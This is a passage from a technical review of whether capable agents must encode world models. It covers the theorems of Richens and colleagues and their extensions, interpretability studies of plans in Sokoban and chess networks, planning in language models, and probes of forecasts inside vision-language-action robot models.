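Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure, which compares runs of successes with runs of failures. They generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They then trained agents on random wanderings of 500 to 10,000 steps, ten agents for each length.

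Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the worst-case δ was 1 and Theorem 1 gave no guarantee about any of them. The procedure still worked. With questions of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. To compare agents of different ability, Richens and colleagues found the greatest depth n at which each agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04. The average error fell roughly as 1/√n, similar to the rate in the theorem.

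The procedure used only the agents' choices, but these agents were model-based. The experiment is therefore a positive control that tests whether a method can find a forward model in a system known to have one. It provides no evidence that training on demonstrations or reward alone would produce such a model.

The agents' design also helps to explain why deeper questions soon brought little improvement. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. Since the agents planned with their own models, the procedure recovered those models, including their mistakes. Richens and colleagues give a version of the theorem for this case. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model, even where it is wrong about the environment.

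### Tasks that require much less

Theorem 2 concerns agents that pursue only one-step goals, where the desired state must immediately follow the first action. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind need not encode the value of any transition probability. If the goal is to be touching the mug at the next step, the arm only has to send whichever command is more likely to achieve that. It would send the same command whether the two commands' chances of success were 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.06 and 0.05.

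The proof considers the extreme case of a world where every action has exactly the same effects. Any choice is then optimal for any one-step goal, whether the probability of reaching a given state is 0, 1 or anything in between. The agent's choices are compatible with all these values, so no procedure can use them to narrow down the probability. One-step goals could therefore be exempt from a withholding rule. But a one-step policy can still contain some information about its actions. If an optimal policy chooses one command over another, the chosen command must be at least as likely as the other to produce contact in that state.

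Long-term goals don't imply much knowledge either if the agent has only one. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) proved in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that, for an environment with N states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal for a single reward function provides exactly N log₂ m bits of information about the environment. This is because there are mᴺ possible policies, each equally likely to be optimal if all environments are equally likely at the outset. For 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits, whereas a full forward model would have to specify 1,900 independent probabilities. Harwood and colleagues regard the composite goals in Theorem 1 as unnatural and reward as the more usual way to define a task. On their account, a robot that performs one job perfectly has to encode only a small part of what a forward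 model contains.

### Chance, hidden states and uneven skill

Theorem 1 assumes an agent that never acts at random and always sees the true state, but few robots meet both conditions. Many policies choose randomly among several plausible commands, and the mug's handle may be out of the camera's view. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents without these properties.

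Random choice weakens the guarantee. An agent that tossed a coin for every bet would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, but its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes's proof therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5 and has a larger error bound, which rises from 0.10 to about 0.18 with P = 0.5, 25 attempts and no failures. The bound still approaches zero as the goals get deeper, so an agent cannot avoid encoding the environment by adding some randomness.

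The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it covers even an agent that can't see anything useful. Such an agent can carry out either side of a bet by moving at random, since it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action. Only the opening bet requires any knowledge. But this argument depends on goals that refer to the true states, which the agent may achieve without any sign that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result fails when the goals refer only to observations. If every state looked the same, an optimal policy for such goals would not depend on the transition probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long. The extension to hidden states may therefore not apply to robots, since they usually have limited time and developers often define success by what a camera can see.

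Cifuentes also simplified the goals. The alternatives in a bet on 25 grasps cover all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sequences of successes and failures. For deterministic agents, goals with only two sequences are enough, such as "succeed r times in a row or fail q times in a row". The error also shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

Real agents are also better at some tasks than others, so *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the tasks in a test. An agent with a low average failure rate must still encode approximate transition probabilities if enough of the test consists of bets where one side is clearly better.

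Nayebi's results for hidden states concern memory. Suppose an arm has lifted a mug, and the camera's view is the same whether the mug is full or empty. A quick tilt will spill the full one. If the arm's memory is the same after both lifts, the policy must make the same bet on a spill in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. Good performance on such bets therefore requires memory that differs between the two lifts. This is a formal counterpart to the finding that blind navigation agents needed memory to reach their goals.

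What a policy must know to perform well depends on the test. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. If the mug were always empty, a policy that always bet against a spill would always be right. Nayebi also argues that varied tasks favour persistent internal variables that function somewhat like emotions, but does not claim that an agent with such variables feels anything.

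*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with requiring one failure rate for all goals. It proves that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal agent without memory will exceed that rate on some deep enough goal. This happens because small shortfalls multiply across sub-goals. If an agent is 1 per cent less likely than the best policy to achieve each sub-goal, it is less than half as likely as that policy to achieve 70 in a row. Such an agent can't satisfy the conditions of Theorem 1 at every depth, so the model recoverable from it need not become arbitrarily accurate.

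Their alternative is to certify one transition at a time. An auditor could establish that a policy encodes how often a particular grasp succeeds without establishing what it encodes about pushing. With 25 attempts and no failures, their bound on the error is about 0.02. However, the procedure takes the true probability as an input, so the auditor would have to measure the success rate of each grasp before asking whether the policy encodes it.

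### The good regulator theorem and Brooks's alternative

The idea that successful control requires a model dates back at least to 1970, when Conant and Ashby claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. This claim became known as the good regulator theorem, and some researchers cite it as proof that capable agents need internal models.

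Richens and colleagues consider Conant and Ashby's theorem too weak to show that good performance requires an internal model. In their reading, Conant and Ashby proved, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator which makes outcomes as predictable as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action. They then interpreted this mapping from states to actions as a model. But the mapping could be the same action for every state. For example, a robot arm might keep a tray level by locking its joints whatever happens, and that constant command would count as a model of the tray. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, likewise objects that the definition is broad enough to include systems that use no internal model.

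In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add that the original proof is narrower than its title, because it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". In their replacement, whenever an agent keeps itself and its environment within an acceptable range of states, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which change consistently as sensory input arrives. These beliefs may be trivial. The locked arm's only belief might be that the tray is somewhere in the range where locking works. The interpretation also depends partly on the observer, who decides what counts as acceptable. This definition is of little use to an auditor, because every working thermostat has a model under it. Theorem 1 is more demanding, because the model it recovers contains numerical predictions about particular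 actions, which an auditor can compare with what happens.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). Richens and colleagues summarise his position as being that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from repeated perception and action without learned representations. A robot arm has little need to predict where its gripper will be in a tenth of a second if its camera is about to show it. Richens and colleagues accept that the success of model-free agents has largely supported Brooks, but cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models anyway. Harwood and colleagues say Brooks was arguing against the explicit representations that engineers of the time designed by hand, and note that his argument does not rule out implicit models.

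Much of the disagreement depends on how often an agent must commit to an action before it can see the result. In the bets behind Theorem 1, the agent's first move settles which alternative it can complete, and it has to make that move before seeing any results. It can't use the world as its own model for grasps that haven't happened yet. A robot that can try, look and try again rarely faces such a choice when it picks up mugs. It faces such choices more often when mistakes are serious or irreversible, as when it must decide whether to carry a pan of hot oil or call for help. Brooks's view is therefore most plausible for robots that get fast feedback on tasks where mistakes are easy to correct, and Theorem 1 matters most when a robot must choose well among long courses of action at the first attempt.

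### What the theorem implies for robots

Theorem 1 concerns information that an auditor can recover from a policy's behaviour, which may not correspond to any component inside the policy. For example, a policy could be a table that lists the correct opening move for each of the 50,000 bets. The procedure would recover the transition probabilities from this table, even though no entry is a probability and nothing in the table computes a prediction. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

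They also infer that the activations of a sufficiently capable network must contain the model, because the network's choices depend on its activations. This is true only in a weak sense. For any one bet, the activations need only determine a choice between left and right. The auditor gets the figure of 0.70 only by combining the choices from many different bets. A probe could therefore find no action-conditional prediction in activations recorded during an ordinary reach for a mug, and this would not contradict the theorem.

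Conversely, a robot might have an accurate forward model but plan badly with it, and so fail the bets. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure could miss such knowledge. A probe might find it, but neither kind of test can replace the other.

Current VLAs probably don't meet the theorem's conditions. A bet specifies an action for the agent to repeat, while a VLA's instructions usually describe a result, such as a mug on a shelf. An instruction to send one particular motor command 25 times would be unlike anything in its robot training. The goals are also shallow. Even if a chain of five tasks from the CALVIN benchmark counted as a single goal of depth five, a perfect policy would get an error bound as loose as 0.35 for an event with even odds. Many VLAs are also brittle, so a low failure rate on familiar tasks may not extend to new ones. And the proof assumes that the agent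 can return to an earlier state and try again, which an arm that breaks the mug can't do. VLAs may still have forward models, but their present performance doesn't prove it.

The version of the theorem closest to robotics comes from Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. Each action in this version is a whole skill, such as picking up an orange block, carried out by a ready-made controller. They proved that an agent competent at long sequences of these skills must encode a partial world model. The model covers only the skills that the situation affords, meaning those that would have their intended result if the robot tried them. For example, a situation affords picking up a block when the gripper is next to it, but not when the gripper is across the room.

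Khetarpal and colleagues separate skills that depend on how the robot is built, such as lifting any uncovered block, from those that matter only for a particular task. Knowledge of the first kind comes closer to self-prediction because it concerns what the robot's body can do, but it covers only the result of a complete skill, not how the joints move during it. In experiments on a simulated tabletop, the team gave a language model the explicit job of predicting the next state and showed that search worked better when it considered only afforded actions. These experiments don't test whether a policy learns what its body can do from learning to act.

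Whether a recovered model counts as self-prediction depends on what the states describe. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a cleaning robot moves between states such as being in the kitchen, so the model would predict the robot's location but nothing else about its body. When the actions are motor commands, the Markov condition requires the state to include the arm's posture, because the same command moves the gripper to different places from different postures. A full table of transition probabilities would then include predictions about the arm itself. A policy would have to encode those predictions only if its goals tested them, and a request to fetch a mug seldom specifies the elbow's angle. The table would also list the elbow's movement and a mug's fall in the same way, without marking the elbow as part of the robot.

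## A Sokoban agent that learned to plan without a world model

The clearest case of prediction arising in a network trained only to act comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so one careless push can leave a box stuck against a wall for good. Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model is little help here, because by the time the player sees that a box is stuck, the push can't be undone. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply either, because it assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and no sequence of moves frees a box from a corner. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out whether a Sokoban agent predicts anything.

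### The agent

In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent could learn to plan on its own. They used ordinary model-free reinforcement learning to train a flexible general-purpose network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), with no planning procedure built in.

In the version that later studies examined most closely, the network has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board that holds 32 numbers for every square. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights for every square. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next. No component predicts what the board will look like after a move.

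In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a Sokoban agent without a world model for 250 million moves on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. The agent lost a little reward with every move, gained some for each box on a target, and gained more for finishing the level. After training, it solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had never seen. It had no pretrained backbone and no demonstrations, so its whole training history is known, which is rarely true of a robot policy. The only prediction it was directly trained to make was an estimate of future reward.

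The agent also solved more levels when the experimenters made it stand still for the first few moves. A pause would also help a person who plans. But a network might use the extra time to apply a long list of rules of thumb more thoroughly, so this result doesn't settle whether the agent plans.

### Three conditions for planning

Bush and colleagues call an agent a planner if it meets three conditions:

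- it forms plans, meaning possible sequences of future actions;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- these plans guide what it does.

The usual definition of planning in reinforcement learning also requires an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and accept any method of predicting consequences. The evaluation condition bears most directly on self-prediction. An agent that rejects a plan because it would end badly must have predicted the result of actions it never takes, which goes beyond a closed-loop forecast.

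A small board with one box illustrates how they tested the conditions. A is the agent, B the box, T the target and # a wall. Walls surround the board.

```
     a  b  c  d  e
1    A  .  .  .  .
2    .  B  .  .  .
3    .  .  #  .  .
4    .  .  .  T  .
5    .  .  .  .  .
```

The box can reach the target in four pushes by two routes. In one, the agent pushes it down twice, from b2 to b4, and then right twice. In the other, the agent pushes it right twice, from b2 to d2, and then down twice. Both routes take the agent seven moves, including the steps to get behind the box. Pushing the box into row 5 would make the level unsolvable, because the agent could never stand below it to push it back up.

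### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent planning on a grid would track two things for each square, the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label is "never" if no such visit or push is still to come, so it changes to "never" after the last one. If the agent takes the route that starts downwards, the correct box labels are "down" at b2 and b3, "right" at b4 and c4, and "never" everywhere else. The labels for the agent's movement include "from above" at b2 and "from the right" at a3, where it steps aside to get behind the box.

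For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict which of five labels applies to a square from the 32 activations the network stores there. Such a probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a route itself. The baseline was an equally simple probe that received the contents of the square instead of the activations. At b3, its input would show only that the square is empty. The activation probes did far better than this baseline, and far better than one that also received the contents of the eight surrounding squares. Giving the activation probes the surrounding squares' activations barely improved them, which suggests that the network stores the plan for each square at that square's position.

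Another set of probes was used to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. Even with access to the activations for the whole board, these probes only slightly outperformed their baseline. The agent apparently stores the routes it plans to take without storing which move it will make at each step, so an auditor who looked only for a list of upcoming actions would have found very little.

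These labels describe what the agent went on to do, so the probes establish only a closed-loop forecast. The baselines were also easy to beat, because one small patch doesn't contain enough information to trace a route.

Bush and colleagues first evaluated the agent by watching its decoded plans change. In one level, the first plan pushed a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting behind the box. Over the next few ticks, the plan switched to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the experimenters added walls partway through, and the plan changed to go around them. They picked these examples by eye, but they also measured improvement across 1,000 games. When they held the agent still for five moves, with nothing on the board changing, the probes' predictions of what it would later do became steadily more accurate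 over the 15 extra ticks.

### Overwriting the plan

To test whether the plans guide the agent, Bush and colleagues changed them. A linear probe has a list of 32 weights, w, for each label. Adding this list to a square's activations g,

g′ = g + w,

makes the probe more likely to read that label there. If the network uses the same code, it should act as though the label were part of its plan.

The experimenters built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They added the "never" vector along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In half of the levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. They counted a trial as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size. The table gives the percentage of successful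 trials, averaged over five sets of vectors.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors succeeded more often than one might expect, perhaps because any strong disturbance along the short route favors the long one. Their success rate varied widely between sets, with a standard deviation above 30 points for the agent's route. The probe vectors varied by less than three points and did better than the random ones in every layer, so their success is unlikely to be due to chance. They did worst on box routes in the first layer, where they failed almost half the time.

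Bush and colleagues also probed versions of the agent saved after every million moves of early training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well. This fits the idea that the plans produce the benefit, although many abilities improve together during training. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a study of another DRC agent, found that the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps. The benefit then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the agent no longer needed extra time there.

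### How the network builds and abandons a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism, based on the weights of the agent from that 2024 study. A channel is one of the 32 numbers, taken across every square of the board. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carry parts of a plan. In a box-down channel, for example, a high value at b2 means that a box at b2 will get pushed down, and this can be read without a probe. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others the period after that, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square at different times.

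When the experimenters erased the information that the 59 path channels carried over from the previous move, the agent's success rate on medium levels fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The difference isn't due to the number of channels, because erasing this information from 37 path channels chosen at random still reduced the success rate by 41.3 per cent.

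The weights that extend a route are called plan extension kernels. Write D for a box-down channel and R for a box-right channel. Leaving out the other directions and much of the network's detail, the update for square b3 on the small board is roughly

D(b3) ← w·D(b2) + w′·D(b4) + u·R(a3) + u′·R(b4) − v·R(b3).

The first term extends a route forwards, since a box pushed down from b2 lands on b3. The second extends it backwards, since a box pushed down from b3 lands on b4, where the route continues. The terms with u and u′ do the same around a corner. Because u and u′ are smaller than w and w′, the network tends to extend routes in a straight line. The last term makes the two directions compete for the same square.

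On the small board, the network would begin by raising D and R at b2, where the box is, and R at c4 and D at d3, the squares from which one push finishes the level. Activity then spreads from both ends. The downward route grows from b2 to b3 while the last stretch grows back from c4 to b4, and they meet. The same happens on the other side of the wall. The network then holds two complete routes, and at b2 each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains active. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, the weights slightly favoured down over right, which settled the choice by the second move on a test level with two equally good routes. When they removed the weights through which the two directions compete, both routes stayed active.

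Now suppose that c4 is also a wall. The box can no longer turn right at b4, and only the route through d2 works. The network puts negative values in its path channels at walls, and the kernels that spread a route also spread these values. A negative value at c4 would lower R at b4, then D at b3 and b2, until the network selects the route to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues saw this kind of backtracking on a larger level, where a route ran into a wall and the negative value travelled back to the last junction. When they changed the sign of the value at the wall, the network tried to send the box straight through it. They repeated the change on cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had collapsed next to a negative value. The change prevented the collapse in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones.

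Four other networks, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. The account is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the channels or explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Sometimes moving the agent by one square changes the chosen plan for no good reason. The spread of negative values from walls also doesn't obviously explain why the agent avoided the blocked corridor that Bush and colleagues described, where the problem was that it would have nowhere to stand.

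### Is the inference circular?

Richens and colleagues object that inferring a world model from consistent responses to intervention risks circularity, and the probe experiments may be open to this objection. Bush and colleagues chose labels that a planner would need, found activations that correlate with them, changed those activations and saw the agent act as a planner would. But the response is evidence of a changed prediction only if the agent acts on predictions, which is the point in question. The activations at each square might instead encode only which way to move when the agent gets there. Adding "down" at a junction would then change the agent's move at that square, and the agent would take the long route without predicting anything.

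The steering results alone can't exclude this, because in an agent that carries out its plans, the same activation can be both a forecast of a push and an instruction to make it. The changes over the 15 ticks help a little, since they show the agent rearranging the signposts before it moves.

The weights are better evidence, because researchers can check them without assuming anything about why the agent acts. In Sokoban, pushing a box down moves it one square down, and the box-down kernel moves activity one square down. Taufeeque and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict behaviour that a sensible planner would not show. They started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, but an observer who assumed that the agent was planning well would have predicted the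 shorter one. The mechanism selects whichever route connects first and most strongly, which is usually the shorter one. In another test, they multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2. The agent then solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained on boards 10 squares wide.

So the circularity objection is fairly strong against a probe combined with a steering vector, but much weaker against a mechanism traced through the weights. Researchers usually have only the probe and the steering vector for larger networks.

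### How much self-prediction the agent has

The Sokoban agent clearly represents the present state, which it receives as input, and makes closed-loop forecasts. The steering and channel-erasure experiments also show that it uses these forecasts to choose its moves.

The evidence for action-conditional prediction is good but partial. The network briefly represents where a box would go under two different pushes from the same square, though the agent will make only one of them. Each direction has its own kernel, which gives the correct new square. This is close to a forward model of a single box, but Taufeeque and colleagues claim only that the kernels are part of a learned transition model. Nobody has held a full board fixed, swapped the action and checked whether the network predicts the whole resulting board, including where the agent could then walk.

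The agent shows no evidence of prediction specific to its own body and sensors. It sees the board from above, and its view doesn't shift when it moves. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from some levels, the network still planned routes for the boxes. Nothing in Sokoban moves unless the agent moves it, so the agent never needs to distinguish changes it caused from changes it didn't. It therefore resembles AlphaGo, which Butlin and colleagues treated as an agent without a body despite its planning. The Sokoban agent would probably not meet their embodiment indicator.

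A rule about which components to withhold would still permit this agent, because its designers included no forward model and no loss for predicting the board. Yet training on reward produced at least part of a forward model.

### Other networks and another game

The DRC design suits Sokoban unusually well, because its memory has the same layout as the board and a push affects only neighbouring squares. So Bush and colleagues repeated their tests on other agents. One had nine layers and a single tick per move, which makes it a more ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2 per cent of new levels, and the probes detected both kinds of label in its later layers.

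They also trained a ResNet, a network that passes its input through a long series of layers and has no memory. The probes found plans here too, and the plans became more accurate from one layer to the next, as if each layer served as a tick. Box routes were clearest around the tenth of the network's 24 blocks, and the agent's own path around the sixteenth. Steering worked very well in the first layer even though the probes were less accurate there, so the layer where a probe reads a plan best may not be the one where changing the plan has the most effect. A network evidently doesn't need recurrence to learn something like planning, although this one still kept a separate set of numbers for each square.

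The results from Mini PacMan, a game in which an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, are much weaker. Bush and colleagues had little success using probes to decode the direction from which the agent would next enter a square. After some experimentation, they could decode which squares it would leave within the next 16 moves. Trying several labels until one works makes a chance success more likely, and they report no steering experiments for this agent. They call the results very preliminary and say that nobody knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

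The lack of a grid may be the main obstacle for robots. Bush and colleagues expect that their probes for single squares would not suit agents that control simulated bodies with ordinary fully connected networks. An auditor would have to guess which quantities a robot arm's policy might use to plan, then search all the activations in a layer for them.

### Look-ahead in chess

A study of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, makes a stronger case for generality. The engine normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single forward pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not, and tested whether it represented the player's second move, the one after the opponent's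 reply.

A probe could read the destination of that later move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers altered the position slightly and copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original. Copying them at the later move's destination could reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Copying them at other squares had much less effect. The researchers also found a component that passes information from the later move's destination back to the first move's destination.

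In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for representations of later moves in the same network. He found traces of the seventh move in a sequence, counting both players' moves, although the probe's accuracy was low for that move. The network also represented alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made it choose the other, which is some evidence that it compares the results of different actions. How far ahead it looked, and which components it used, depended heavily on the type of puzzle.

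Leela, however, learned to look ahead with help from a model. Its training data came from games in which an earlier network searched through possible continuations, using the rules of chess to work out each resulting position. Leela learned to imitate the conclusions of that search, which shows that imitating a planner can teach a network to look ahead. Robot policies trained on human demonstrations also imitate planners, but their training data contains far less information about the alternatives the person considered.

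A network can also compute a plan without acting on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each intermediate layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output, which usually favoured a quieter, safer move. Tests like those of Jenner and colleagues showed that look-ahead was working normally in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to counter its bias towards safe moves, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. An auditor who judged by the moves alone would have concluded that the network had not computed the solution. This complicates Bush and colleagues' condition that plans guide the agent's actions, because a network may satisfy it in some positions and not in others.

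### Planning in language models

Language models matter here because VLAs are built on them. A language model's actions are the words it writes, so planning means choosing a later word in advance and then choosing the words before it to fit. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require evidence that the same internal representation causes the model both to write the later word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

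They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" where it was needed. It had internal features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article, and switching such features off made the correct article less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had weaker versions of this mechanism, and amplifying the features improved their answers.

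This is planning one word ahead, and the models rarely planned further. When the models completed rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme by altering features at the end of the first line, at least in the larger models. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did. The models seemed to carry the required sound forward and select a matching word near the end of the line.

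Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that a probe alone can mislead, because it can find accurate information at a position where the model hardly uses it. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. This redirected up to 63 per cent of Gemma-3-27B's completions but had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which continued to take the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

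Different models may also solve the same task differently. Earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picked a rhyme such as "rabbit" in advance and wrote the line to end on it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same opening line to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. It also produced a rhyme, but they found no sign that it had chosen the word before reaching the end of the line. On programming problems, Gemma sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one token to the next.

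In models the size of most VLA backbones, these studies found only early or occasional planning. A robot policy is therefore unlikely to inherit a general tendency to plan from its backbone, although robot training could still produce one. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language training creates little pressure to plan, because the training text supplies the correct next word even when the model hasn't prepared for it. Demonstrations likewise supply the correct next command when training a robot. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure on models that face the consequences of their own choices, as in reinforcement learning. If they are right, a VLA trained with reinforcement learning is more likely to plan than one trained only on human demonstrations.

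## What probes find inside vision-language-action models

The backbones of most VLAs show only early signs of planning, but robot training could still teach a VLA what its commands will do. Several teams have looked for this knowledge by training probes on VLA activations. They usually score a probe by R², which compares its errors with those of a guess that is always the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of the average's squared errors).

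A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Many probes on VLAs score well, but it is much harder to tell why, because a probe can use anything that correlates with the right answer in its training data.

### The arm's position and its next command

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four VLAs: OpenVLA and π0-FAST, which output commands as tokens, and π0 and π0.5, which use flow matching. The data came from the LIBERO simulator and two collections of real robot recordings, DROID and BridgeData V2. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all positions in the input and tried to read the command and the state of the arm, such as the gripper's position. The probes recovered states and commands from both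 kinds of model, and states were generally easier to read. π0.5 had the highest average R² on LIBERO and DROID.

Buurmeijer and colleagues' findings about OpenVLA changed between versions of their work. Their ICML abstract describes OpenVLA's action-relevant features as "poorly linearly separable" and contrasts them with π0.5's, which probes recovered accurately. The current version instead reports that linear probes work on both designs, though how well varies with the model, the dataset and the feature. One possible reason for the change is that an earlier set of experiments tested π0.5 on LIBERO and OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, so a difference between the datasets could have looked like a difference between the models. An auditor who had read only the abstract might have expected to find little in OpenVLA and stopped early.

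Unsurprisingly, the activations contain the next command, since the network computes its output from them. Finding the gripper's position is more interesting in OpenVLA than it would be in a model that receives the joint angles as input, because OpenVLA has to work out the position from a single image. Neither result concerns the effects of a command.

Together, however, they make a forecast very easy for a probe to produce. Write h for the activations, and suppose that one linear probe reads the gripper's position as u·h and another reads the commanded step as v·h. The position after the step is then

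u·h + v·h = (u + v)·h,

which is also linear in h. A probe trained to predict the next position can therefore find the answer even if no part of the network ever adds the step to the position. The probe does the adding.

### Forecasting the next images from OpenVLA

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari and colleagues looked for information about the future. They used 400 episodes from LIBERO, 100 from each of its four sets of tasks, with 66,931 time steps in all. For each step t, they took OpenVLA's embedding of the camera image, which is the list of numbers its vision encoder produces, averaged over the patches of the image. They then trained probes to predict how this embedding would change over the next K steps:

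Δe = e(t + K) − e(t), for K = 1, 3, 10 and 30.

The probes received activations from layer 7, 15, 22 or 30 of the language model, averaged over positions. Some were linear and others were small neural networks. The best scores on data that played no part in training were:

| LIBERO tasks | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
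| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Layer 7 gave the best forecasts for one step, and layers 15 and 22 gave the best forecasts for 10 and 30 steps. Baseline probes given the raw embedding instead of activations did worse in all 16 cases. But in an early version of OpenVLA, the raw embedding sometimes did better than the activations. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model that emerges during training.

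Molinari and colleagues define the probes' target as a closed-loop forecast, in which the embeddings follow e(t + 1) = F(e(t)) under a fixed policy and F does not take an action as input. The LIBERO dataset consists of recorded demonstrations, so the future being predicted was probably the demonstrator's, regardless of what OpenVLA would have done in the same position. They also prove that a linear probe can recover such a forecast from the activations of an ideal policy, given unlimited data and unlimited features. But the proof requires only a rich enough set of features, so it would apply equally well to features from a network that had never controlled a robot.

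### Why the scores rise with the horizon

The probe forecasts much better 30 steps ahead than one step ahead. Molinari and colleagues explain that random variation dominates the change over one step, whereas the arm's steady movement stands out over longer periods. That is probably part of the reason, but the choice of target also contributes.

Suppose a forecaster has to predict the change from each roll of a die to the next. Always answering "3.5 minus the present roll" gives an R² of 0.5, although the present roll contains no information about the next one. The change is the next roll minus the present roll, so the present roll accounts for half the variance in the change.

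The same applies to Δe, because e(t) is part of it. Take any one number in the embedding, suppose that it varies as much at the later time as at the earlier one, and let ρ be the correlation between its two values. The best linear prediction of the change from the present value alone then has

R² = (1 − ρ)/2.

If the images barely change and ρ is 0.8, the score is 0.1. As the images become less alike, ρ falls towards 0 and the score rises towards 0.5. Molinari and colleagues found that the similarity between embeddings falls smoothly as K grows. The score could therefore rise from roughly 0.1 to 0.5 without any improvement in forecasting.

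This also weakens their significance tests. They shuffled the targets 100 times for each of the 123 probes with a positive R², and no probe did as well on shuffled targets as on the real ones. But a probe could pass this test just by reading the present embedding e(t), since shuffling separates e(t) from the target that contains it.

### What the baseline didn't have

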